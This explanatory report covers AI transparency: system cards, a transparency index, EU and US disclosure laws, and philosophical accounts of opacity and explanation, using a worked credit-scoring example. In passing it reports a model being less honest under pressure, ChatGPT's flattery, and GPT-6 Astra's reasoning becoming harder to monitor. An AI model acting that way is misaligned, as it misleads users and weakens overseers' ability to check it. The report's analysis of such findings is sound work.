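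Anthropic's card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no amounts or sources. This description is so general that it would be hard to prove wrong even with the data at hand. A bank could not use it to find out whether the model had learned from out-of-date lending rules.

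Some conclusions are judgements that nobody could settle by repeating a test. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace the rare experts a team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Its reasons include the model's weak original ideas and errors that only an expert would catch. It also publishes conflicting results, in which two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero. Readers can use this evidence to dispute the conclusion, which they could not do if Anthropic had only stated that the risk is low.

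Anthropic also reports many unfavorable findings, for instance that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. These admissions are credible, but the company may still have left things out.

Regular readers of these cards tend to look for differences from one to the next. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review of Anthropic's November 2026 card, concentrates on what is new. This is sensible because the cards are long, but it works only if the tests stay the same. For the September card, Anthropic had updated the software for a virology test that uses images. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. Under the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which is plausible, and it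 printed both sets of scores. If it had printed only the new ones, a reader might have concluded that Opus 5 had got worse at virology.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One card cannot show whether a developer discloses more or less than others. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University and other institutions have compared developers in an index of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They then discussed their disagreements and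 let the companies respond.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition is the latest as of early December 2026.

Companies disclosed least about how they made their models. They averaged 9 of the 34 points for resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned 3 or fewer. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose information about their data. But IBM earned every point for resources, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

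Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee disclosure of anything else. Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their main models, and as a group they outscored the others, but three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs taking the top three places. This is likely because business customers have more bargaining power than individual subscribers and can refuse to buy a product without documentation.

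Some of the indicators cover the information that monitoring requires. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models. Six of them, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a customer to tell which version produced an answer. None publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

### Results that others can reproduce

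Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the developer releases the code and the prompts (the exact text that testers gave the model). The code determines how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how a program marks its answers. Any of these can change the score, as the two versions of Anthropic's virology test suggest. An outsider who has the code, the prompts and access to the model can run the same test and look for errors in it. If an outsider gets a different score without the code and prompts, the only reason may be that the tests were different.

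Few companies met this standard in 2025:

| Subject of the tests | Companies that published results | Companies that also released code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks, tested before release | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Effect of safeguards in the model | 3 of 13 | 0 |

The pattern fits the companies' interests. Good results on capabilities attract customers, while results on risks may help someone who later sues.

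No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap matters because a model can do well on questions that were in its training data without being able to answer new ones. Suppose the software company tests its credit model on 1,000 past loans, 300 of which were also in the training data. The model errs on 1 per cent of those 300 and 10 per cent of the other 700, which makes 73 errors and an error rate of 7.3 per cent. New applicants were not in the training data, so the bank should expect an error rate of 10 per cent for them. Releasing the code and prompts would not reveal the problem, because anyone who repeated the test would get the same 7.3 per cent.

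### What the scores measure

The researchers changed the index, so the drop from 58 to 41 does not show that companies disclosed less. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 9 stayed the same, and 36 came from revising, splitting or merging earlier ones. Some indicators also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a loose description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

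The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the index fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to the researchers' own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports on six companies themselves, including Anthropic, and could use only public information. A company that writes its own report can earn points by disclosing information for the first time.

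There is still some evidence that developers are actually disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the stricter indicators explain an unknown part of those drops. IBM and Writer raised their scores under the same indicators.

A high score is also weak evidence that anyone understands the model. The index measures disclosure, and a developer earns as many points for publishing a chart of how its staff are organised as for reporting the overlap between training data and tests. A company can also earn some points by stating that it does not have the information and naming the supplier that does. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers, but readers still do not learn how much energy the model used.

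Scores depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64 per cent, compared with 41 in the Stanford index. The higher average does not necessarily mean that developers had become more open, because *MÖVE* scored individual models, and its ten highest-scoring ones all have open weights. The highest score, 90 per cent, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers designed it with the Act in mind.

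### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles different recipients to different information, and much of it does not apply yet. The bank's credit scoring system is "high-risk" under the Act, a category that also includes systems for hiring and policing. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are "general-purpose" models, which have separate rules.

| Recipient | What the Act entitles them to | Applies from |
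|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | August 2025 for new models |
| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Documentation of what it can and cannot do | August 2025 for new models |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Technical documentation of general-purpose models on request; reports of serious incidents with the most powerful ones | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
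| The deployer of a high-risk system, such as the bank | Instructions for use, and a system that keeps logs | December 2027 |
| National authorities | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | December 2027 |
| The person affected | Notice that a high-risk system helped decide their case | December 2027 |

Article 13, on instructions, is the most useful provision for the bank. The developer has to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. This would give the bank most of what it needs to know about the system's expected behaviour in order to monitor it. But the developer has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so it could leave out figures for the self-employed. It must also describe changes that it planned when it first certified the system, but the Article does not expressly require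 it to warn the bank of unplanned ones. A careful bank would use its contract to require both the figures for the self-employed and notice of unplanned changes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It does not expressly require a credit-scoring system's logs to include the model version. Logs must be kept for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. A borrower may take two years to default, so a bank that kept its logs for only six months could lose the record of a score before it learned whether the score was right.

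Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data, partly from deployers, on how the system performs after it is sold. The bank has to monitor the system in operation and pass relevant findings to the developer. If both do this properly, the developer will learn how the system's scores compare with repayments.

The developer must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. An incident is serious if it involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Refusing loans to women because they are women would probably qualify, but a high error rate among self-employed applicants probably would not, even if it affected many people.

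None of these duties binds the software company or the bank yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The delay was meant partly to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards could settle details that the Act leaves open. Until the duties apply, the bank has to obtain the information by contract. Systems already on the market at the new date will be exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly.

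The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Under Article 53, developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Stanford index found companies especially secretive about training data, so the summaries should provide some new information, though only in outline. Developers must give the AI Office fuller documentation of how they trained and tested the model on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

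The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a developer to correct a problem. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to run evaluations matters most for claims like those in Anthropic's card, because the AI Office can test a model itself, while an ordinary reader has to trust the company. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment also expanded the Office's enforcement role.

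### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of the largest and most capable models, called "frontier" models, and places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It would not apply to the software company's credit model.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and a system card can serve as this report. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't entitle deployers to any further information, so a bank that built a customer service chatbot on a frontier model would get only what the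 public gets.

The incident reports are unlikely to help such a bank. California does not release them individually and plans to publish only anonymous annual summaries. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so ChatGPT's flattery and the faults in Claude's servers in 2025 would almost certainly have fallen outside it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require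 annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report came from a working group formed after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning behind the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

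They argue that if lawmakers write detailed safety rules now, the technology may soon make them useless, but if lawmakers wait until the risks are clear, serious harm may come first. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices. In exchange, they have to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies can check it. Even if the first rules turn out to be wrong, the disclosures should help lawmakers write better ones.

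This is a reasonable way to regulate something that changes every few months, provided somebody checks that companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, argues that the law gives nobody a systematic way to check. The state can hold a company to its own commitments, but it would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions to learn of a breach. Singer and colleagues are more favourable to the law but also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their study discloses that some contributors have since taken jobs with an interest in the outcome, including one at Anthropic and one at the state office that handles incident reports.

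The Illinois audits address this weakness, since an auditor can compare a company's records with its promises without waiting for a tip. How much the audits reveal will depend on the access auditors get.

The federal government has taken a different approach, which may give officials extensive information but gives the public very little. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information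 on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

Keeping the test questions secret can be sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass them. Keeping the framework itself secret is harder to justify, because a hospital or bank that hears a model has been through federal testing cannot tell which dangers the officials looked for or what result would have stopped the release.

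### Who sets the definitions

A regulator with full access may still be checking a company against standards the company wrote. Under SB 53, each large developer writes the framework that the state enforces, so a developer that commits to less has fewer commitments it can break. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules on some of the law's definitions, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology send the legislature recommended changes.

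Martino Lena makes the same objection to the European system. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code specifies the stages at which they must disclose something but lets them decide much of what is relevant and what justification is adequate. Some of these decisions look technical but are choices about which mistakes to risk.

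OpenAI made one such choice when it tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities. The model refused some of the tasks, and OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose that a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 per cent if refusals count as successes and 40 per cent if they count as failures. If the threshold for extra safeguards were 50 per cent, the choice would decide whether the model needed them. OpenAI chose the more cautious method and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the card does not identify this as a choice and that nobody required OpenAI to do so.

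Some such choices would remain even with better science. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model because it regarded training the model to behave well as the main safeguard. An outside expert could measure the loss of monitorability more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development at which such judgements arise. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but they could still decide as they wished, even if that meant choosing a lax standard. The Office could then compare companies and challenge one that stood out. The proposal would add pages to documents that are already very long, but it would give the Office something specific to ask for, such as a second score for Astra that counts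 refusals as failures.

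## Why a fully visible system can still not be understood

Some developers go further than publishing a system card and release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download these open weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weights models were eight of the ten that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

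People can see every weight in these models, but that isn't enough to understand them. A model with 7 billion weights, printed at 5,000 numbers a page, would fill 1.4 million pages. Someone who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would finish in about eight years and still not know whether the model gives sound advice about mortgages.

Open weights are still valuable. A bank that downloads a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and an outside reviewer can test it without asking the developer. These benefits come from running the model, though, not from reading its weights.

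The weights also don't include a record of how the model was trained. Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases with the standard definition of "open source", which the Open Source Initiative maintains. None included the account of training data that the definition requires. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data. Developers can publish all of this if they choose, as a Swiss public consortium did when it released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Even then, a reader would not know what rule the training had produced.

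### Why the numbers do not reveal the rule

A very small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a credit model uses two facts about an applicant: D, the tenths of their income that go on debt payments, and T, the years they have lived at their address. It subtracts T from D, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by 3:

risk points = 3 × max(0, D − T)

A recent mover who spends half their income on debt (D = 5, T = 2) gets 9 risk points. Cutting their payments to 40% of their income would lower this to 6. A long-term resident with the same debt (D = 5, T = 8) gets 0 points, and cutting their payments would make no difference. The reader knows every number in this model but can't give a single answer for how much debt matters, because that depends on how recently the person moved.

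Neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots and many scoring systems, contain many units like this one, with the results of some feeding into others. Thirty units that can each be on or off have about a billion possible combinations, though not all would occur in practice. A language model with 7 billion weights has hundreds of thousands of units.

### Opacity depends on the person

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) gives the most cited definition of this problem. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if, at a given time, that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether to accept the result. The process is "essentially" opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations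 are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. The remark also fits a model's printed weights well.

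Under this definition, a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that this depends on people's interests as well as their knowledge. A loan officer who only has to tell applicants which factors counted may know everything relevant to that task. The engineer who has to repair the same system knows far more about it but may still lack knowledge the repair requires.

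The definition is also strict, since one unknown relevant step is enough to make a process opaque. It therefore cannot distinguish a system that its developers almost understand from one they do not understand at all.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, offers a finer division. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks what a skilled person with full access could know about a program:

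- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the software company's first product was a scorecard whose rules its staff wrote by hand, and one rule took off 20 points for each missed payment. The bank could know this rule without knowing that the code counts a payment due on a Sunday as missed if it arrives on Monday. The bank would then have functional transparency but not structural transparency.

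The company's engineers have the opposite problem with the learned model that replaced the scorecard. They can follow every multiplication in the code but cannot state the overall rule. Creel points out that tracing one case from start to finish would not give them the rule, because the case may have taken an unusually simple path, such as one that ends at once in an error message.

Suppose that one night a data feed puts annual incomes in the field for monthly incomes, so that every applicant appears to earn twelve times as much. An expert could study the rule and the code for weeks without finding anything wrong, because the fault would show only in the record of that night's run. That record would give the bank run transparency even if it knew neither the code nor the rule.

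Distinguishing transparency from understanding helps people ask for the right information. If a bank's approvals suddenly double on a Tuesday, it should check Monday night's data before asking how the algorithm works. A regulator who wants to know whether the system penalises people for moving house needs the rule it applies, because even a perfect log of inputs and scores would give only indirect evidence of that rule.

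### Looking inside to find faults

Creel was partly answering Humphreys, who had advised scientists in an earlier book to stop insisting on transparency where they cannot remove opacity. Humphreys recommended that they instead improve their models by trial and error and treat the steps between the model and its results "as a black box". The argument for relying on a medical system's proven accuracy is similar.

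Creel replies that there is often no independent way to check a computer's results, so examining the process is one of the few ways to notice that something has gone wrong. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The example partly supports both Creel and Humphreys, because the researchers noticed the disagreement from the outputs alone, as Humphreys's advice allows, but had to check details inside the programs, such as the accuracy of the numerical integration, to resolve it.

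Another of Creel's examples supports transparency more clearly. Engineers at Google had an image-recognition network generate pictures of the features it used to recognize dumbbells, and many of the pictures included a muscular arm. The network's training photographs probably showed few dumbbells without someone lifting them. Because the network classified ordinary photographs of dumbbells correctly, the engineers would probably not have discovered this fault from its results. But the pictures did not show which units to alter. Engineers usually correct such a fault by retraining the network on better examples, such as photographs of dumbbells without arms.

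Trial and error works well when results arrive quickly and completely, as they do for a spam filter whose users complain the same day. It works much less well for lending, because defaults appear late and refused applicants leave no repayment record. If the software company discovered that its model treats an empty "employer" field as a sign of risk, the company could suspect a problem with self-employed applicants long before the repayment figures showed one, if they ever did.

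### Useful simplifications

Creel's three forms of transparency describe what there is to know about a system, but not how much of it a person must grasp to understand the system. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines transparency in terms of understanding, so a system is transparent to someone if that person can understand it well enough. On this definition, publishing 1.4 million pages of weights does not make a model transparent to anyone.

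According to Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and they can use that information. A causal pattern is a regular connection in which changing one thing, while holding others fixed, changes another. A loan officer has some understanding of why the system refused an applicant if the officer knows that lower debt reduces the risk points of recent movers and can advise the applicant accordingly.

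Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and can include some falsehood. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand why objects fall, although Einstein's theory is more accurate. Fleisher uses this point to defend methods, such as the well-known LIME, that explain a complex model by building a simpler one. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the original system on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily, and reports which factors had the largest effect.

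Critics call explanations based on a simple model rationalisations. The simple model calculates differently from the original and sometimes gives a different output, so readers may feel that they understand the original when they do not. Fleisher replies that scientific models also differ from what they represent, yet scientists learn a great deal from them.

The small credit model shows the limits of this defence. For the recent mover, LIME would give the formula risk = 3D − 3T, which yields the correct 9 points and correctly predicts the effect of paying off some debt. Applied to the long-term resident, the same formula yields −9 points instead of 0 and wrongly implies that paying off debt would help. The simplification gives real understanding of the first case but a false belief about the second, so it is safe only for people who know where it stops being true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*,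 also defends idealisation in explanations of AI, but treats distinguishing successful idealisations from deceptive explanations as an unsolved problem.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

A reviewer cannot directly observe whether someone understands an explanation. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, therefore describe understanding through six abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is acceptable, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining how it came about, and designing a system that meets given requirements. Training a neural network does not count as designing in this sense, because the developer does not specify how its parts produce the result.

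The abilities later in the list tend to be harder, but there are exceptions. An engineer might be able to explain in detail how a system produced a credit score without knowing enough about lending to judge whether the score was reasonable. People also need different abilities. A refused applicant needs to know what to change before applying again, while an auditor has to predict whether a system that treats groups fairly today will continue to.

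One objection is that people can show an ability without understanding anything, by repeating a memorised explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues answer that a good test would ask people to put the explanation in their own words and make predictions about a range of hypothetical cases. They reject self-reports as a measure of understanding, citing psychological research in which people consistently overestimated how well they understood everyday objects.

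The philosopher Maya Krishnan has suggested dropping the notion of understanding and pursuing goals such as fairness directly. This works for some goals, since a bank can measure a model's error rates for two groups without understanding the model. But human oversight requires somebody to understand the system well enough to know when to overrule it.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

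People also want to learn about the world from a model. A bank might ask why some people fail to repay, which is a different question from why its system gave them low scores. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it represents, and that the model's complexity matters much less.

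Sullivan compares three neural networks whose workings are about equally obscure:

- A network that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless has strong evidence behind it, because doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. It can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- A network called deep patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical conditions more accurately than competing methods. But it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order a test and not only on signs of disease.
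- A third network guessed from dating-site photographs which of two people was gay, and was right for 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women when it had five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the face. The network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other research contradicts the theory.

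The networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why doctors can learn something about cancer from one of them while nobody can learn about the causes of sexual orientation from the photograph network. The comparison is persuasive, but it concerns only what people can learn about the world. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, and an engineer needs that understanding to repair it.

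*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) questions this account and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. Most credit models fit that description. Sullivan has since refined the argument in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* to say that where mistakes would do more harm, a model needs stronger outside evidence and its users need to see more of how it works.

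Suppose the credit model gives lower scores to people who moved recently. Recent movers may be more likely to have lost a job, which makes repayment harder. Or earlier lenders may have charged recent movers higher interest, which pushed more of them into default. The bank could see every weight in the model and still not know which explanation is true. To find out, it could compare people who moved for different reasons, or check whether recent movers still default more often when they pay the same interest as everyone else.

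### Tests a reviewer could set

These accounts suggest practical tests for anyone who claims to understand the credit system. Speith and colleagues describe studies in which participants did similar tasks, such as predicting a model's output for new cases, working out which values would have to change to alter a decision, and looking for the source of a model's failures.

| What the person should be able to do | Task | Result that counts against them |
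|---|---|---|
| Predict the system's behaviour | Say whether it will approve each of 100 new applications, half of which it approves | About 50 right |
| Say what would change it | Name one realistic change that would reverse each of 20 refusals, which the reviewer then tries | The system still refuses most of them |
| Find the source of a fault | Examine ten copies of the system, five of which contain a planted fault | Missed faults, or faults reported in sound copies |
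| Know where it will fail | Name in advance the groups with the highest error rates | Later results point to other groups |
| Link it to the world | Give evidence from outside the training data that a factor affects repayment | The only evidence is that the model uses the factor |

The test should include equal numbers of approved and rejected applications. If the system approved 80 of the 100 applications, a person who always answered "approve" would get 80 right without knowing anything about the system. With an even split, guessing gets about 50 right, and a guesser would reach 65 less than once in 500 attempts. The reviewer should also include unusual combinations, such as long-term residents with high debts, and ask how a change would affect the score as well as whether the system would approve. Someone who had learned only the simplified formula for recent movers would say that paying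 off debt lowers a long-term resident's risk points, but in the small credit model it makes no difference.

Nobody needs to pass every test. A loan officer should be able to predict what the system normally does, because otherwise the officer will not notice when it does something strange. The software company's engineers should be able to find planted faults. If they cannot, the bank has reason to doubt that they would find a real one.

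For a chatbot, the reviewer would have to predict simpler things than the exact wording of an answer, such as whether the model will refuse a request or invent a reference. Having the model's weights lets the reviewer test such predictions easily, but it doesn't make correct predictions much easier, although research on the internals of models may change that.

### The case against inscrutability

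In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. Kroll argues that people who call a system a black box look too closely at its machinery and forget that somebody built it for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use. The paper describes two ways to understand any system without following its calculations.

A reviewer can examine a system through its design, by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements. A reviewer can also examine the system's inputs, outputs and effects. For example, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with later arrests. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, a disparity nobody had reported before.

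Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically, but calls the resulting barrier "illusory" because the organisation chose to build the system that way. Kroll would call it malpractice to train a model on whatever data the organisation had without asking what the model should capture. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. Clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily borrow a suit, so a competent review should reject the model however accurate it looks.

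A bank that uses a neural network to make decisions cannot excuse a harmful one by saying that nobody understands neural networks. The bank chose to use the network and must have had reasons for thinking it adequate. A reviewer can demand those reasons whether or not anyone can interpret the weights.

Design documents and tests are not enough to predict what a learned model will do in a new situation. The documents state what the developer wanted the model to learn, which may differ from what it learned. Google's engineers trained a network to recognise dumbbells, and it learned to detect arms as well. Tests of inputs and outputs cover only the cases that somebody tries. If an application has 20 fields with ten possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applications, and a million tests would cover one in every hundred trillion. Testing is still worthwhile, because most of those combinations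 will never occur and similar applications usually get similar scores, but the system can still go wrong on a rare combination unlike any that was tested. Kroll accepts that audits are not guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanisms.

The argument is also weaker for general-purpose models than for the credit system. A reviewer can judge whether a credit model is fit for estimating defaults, but "fit for purpose" means much less for a chatbot that people use for legal questions, programming and companionship, because its developer never set detailed requirements for most of those uses.

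Kroll's point about choice still applies where a simpler model would work. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Fleisher discusses, argues that for many tasks a model people can read, such as a short list of rules, is about as accurate as a neural network. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do the work of a chatbot, but lending is a plausible candidate because an application contains a few dozen facts that people already know how to interpret. If the software company's engineers fail the tests, the bank can ask for a readable model and compare the two models on the same past loans.

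## What explanations do for the people who receive them

People who ask why a system refused them rarely see the model. They get an explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular output. A person may write it, a separate method such as LIME may calculate it, or the model may produce it. Its usefulness depends on what the recipient has to do next. A loan officer has to decide whether to rely on a score, while a refused applicant has to decide whether to pay off debt, correct a record or complain.

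### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a plumber applies for a loan and scores 540, when the bank requires 560. The bank uses a simple scorecard:

score = 620 − 2 × (percentage of income spent on debt payments) − 20 × (missed payments in the past year) + 5 × (years at current address)

The plumber spends 40 per cent of income on debt payments, has one missed payment on record and has lived at the same address for four years. The score is therefore 620 − 80 − 20 + 20 = 540.

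The bank could show the plumber the whole scorecard. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, call an account of a model's overall behaviour a global explanation and an account of one prediction a local explanation. With the scorecard, the plumber can redo the sum and work out what anyone else would score. If the missed payment is a mistake in the bank's records, the plumber can see that correcting it would raise the score to 560. Showing the whole model in this way works only if it has few rules.

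The bank could instead list the factors that counted most, but to give each one a number it has to compare the plumber with another applicant. A typical approved borrower might spend 25 per cent of income on debt, have no missed payments and have lived at one address for six years, which gives a score of 600. The plumber scored 60 points lower, and the list would attribute 30 of those points to debt, 20 to the missed payment and 10 to the shorter time at the address. If the bank instead used a typical refused applicant, who spends 50 per cent of income on debt, debt would count 20 points in the plumber's favour. Both lists are correct, so a list means little unless the bank names the comparison. Neither list shows how much would have to change for the plumber to be approved.

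A plumber who is refused a loan can learn from a counterfactual explanation what change would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if debt payments had taken 30 per cent of the plumber's income instead of 40, which on €3,000 a month means paying €900 instead of €1,200. Even a bank with a complex model can find such changes by running altered copies of the application through it, without showing the model to anyone.

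But the bank has to choose which change to mention. The plumber would also have reached 560 with no missed payment, or after eight years at the same address. If the missed payment is an error, a plumber who is told only about debt will look for €300 a month when correcting the record would have been enough. The statement also holds only while the model and the cut-off stay the same, and the bank may be using a new version by the time the plumber has spent a year paying off debt and applies again.

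### A visible model and some unusual flats

A simple model with visible workings seems the best of these explanations, since people can derive the others from it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test what people do with such a model.

The researchers recruited participants online in the United States and asked them to estimate the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only two, size and number of bathrooms, while others had a model that used all eight. Within each group, about half saw how much the model added or subtracted for each fact, and the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers chose ordinary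 flats for which the two models predicted the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 in a group with no model. People with a model first guessed what it would predict for a flat, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the workings of the two-factor model were best at guessing its predictions for ten ordinary flats, and those who saw the workings of the eight-factor model were worst, behind even people who saw no workings. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, for flats that sold for $1.2 million on average.

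Better guesses did not lead to more accurate price estimates. People followed the visible two-factor model no more closely than the hidden eight-factor one, although copying either would have made them more accurate. The four groups' average errors differed by at most about $16,000.

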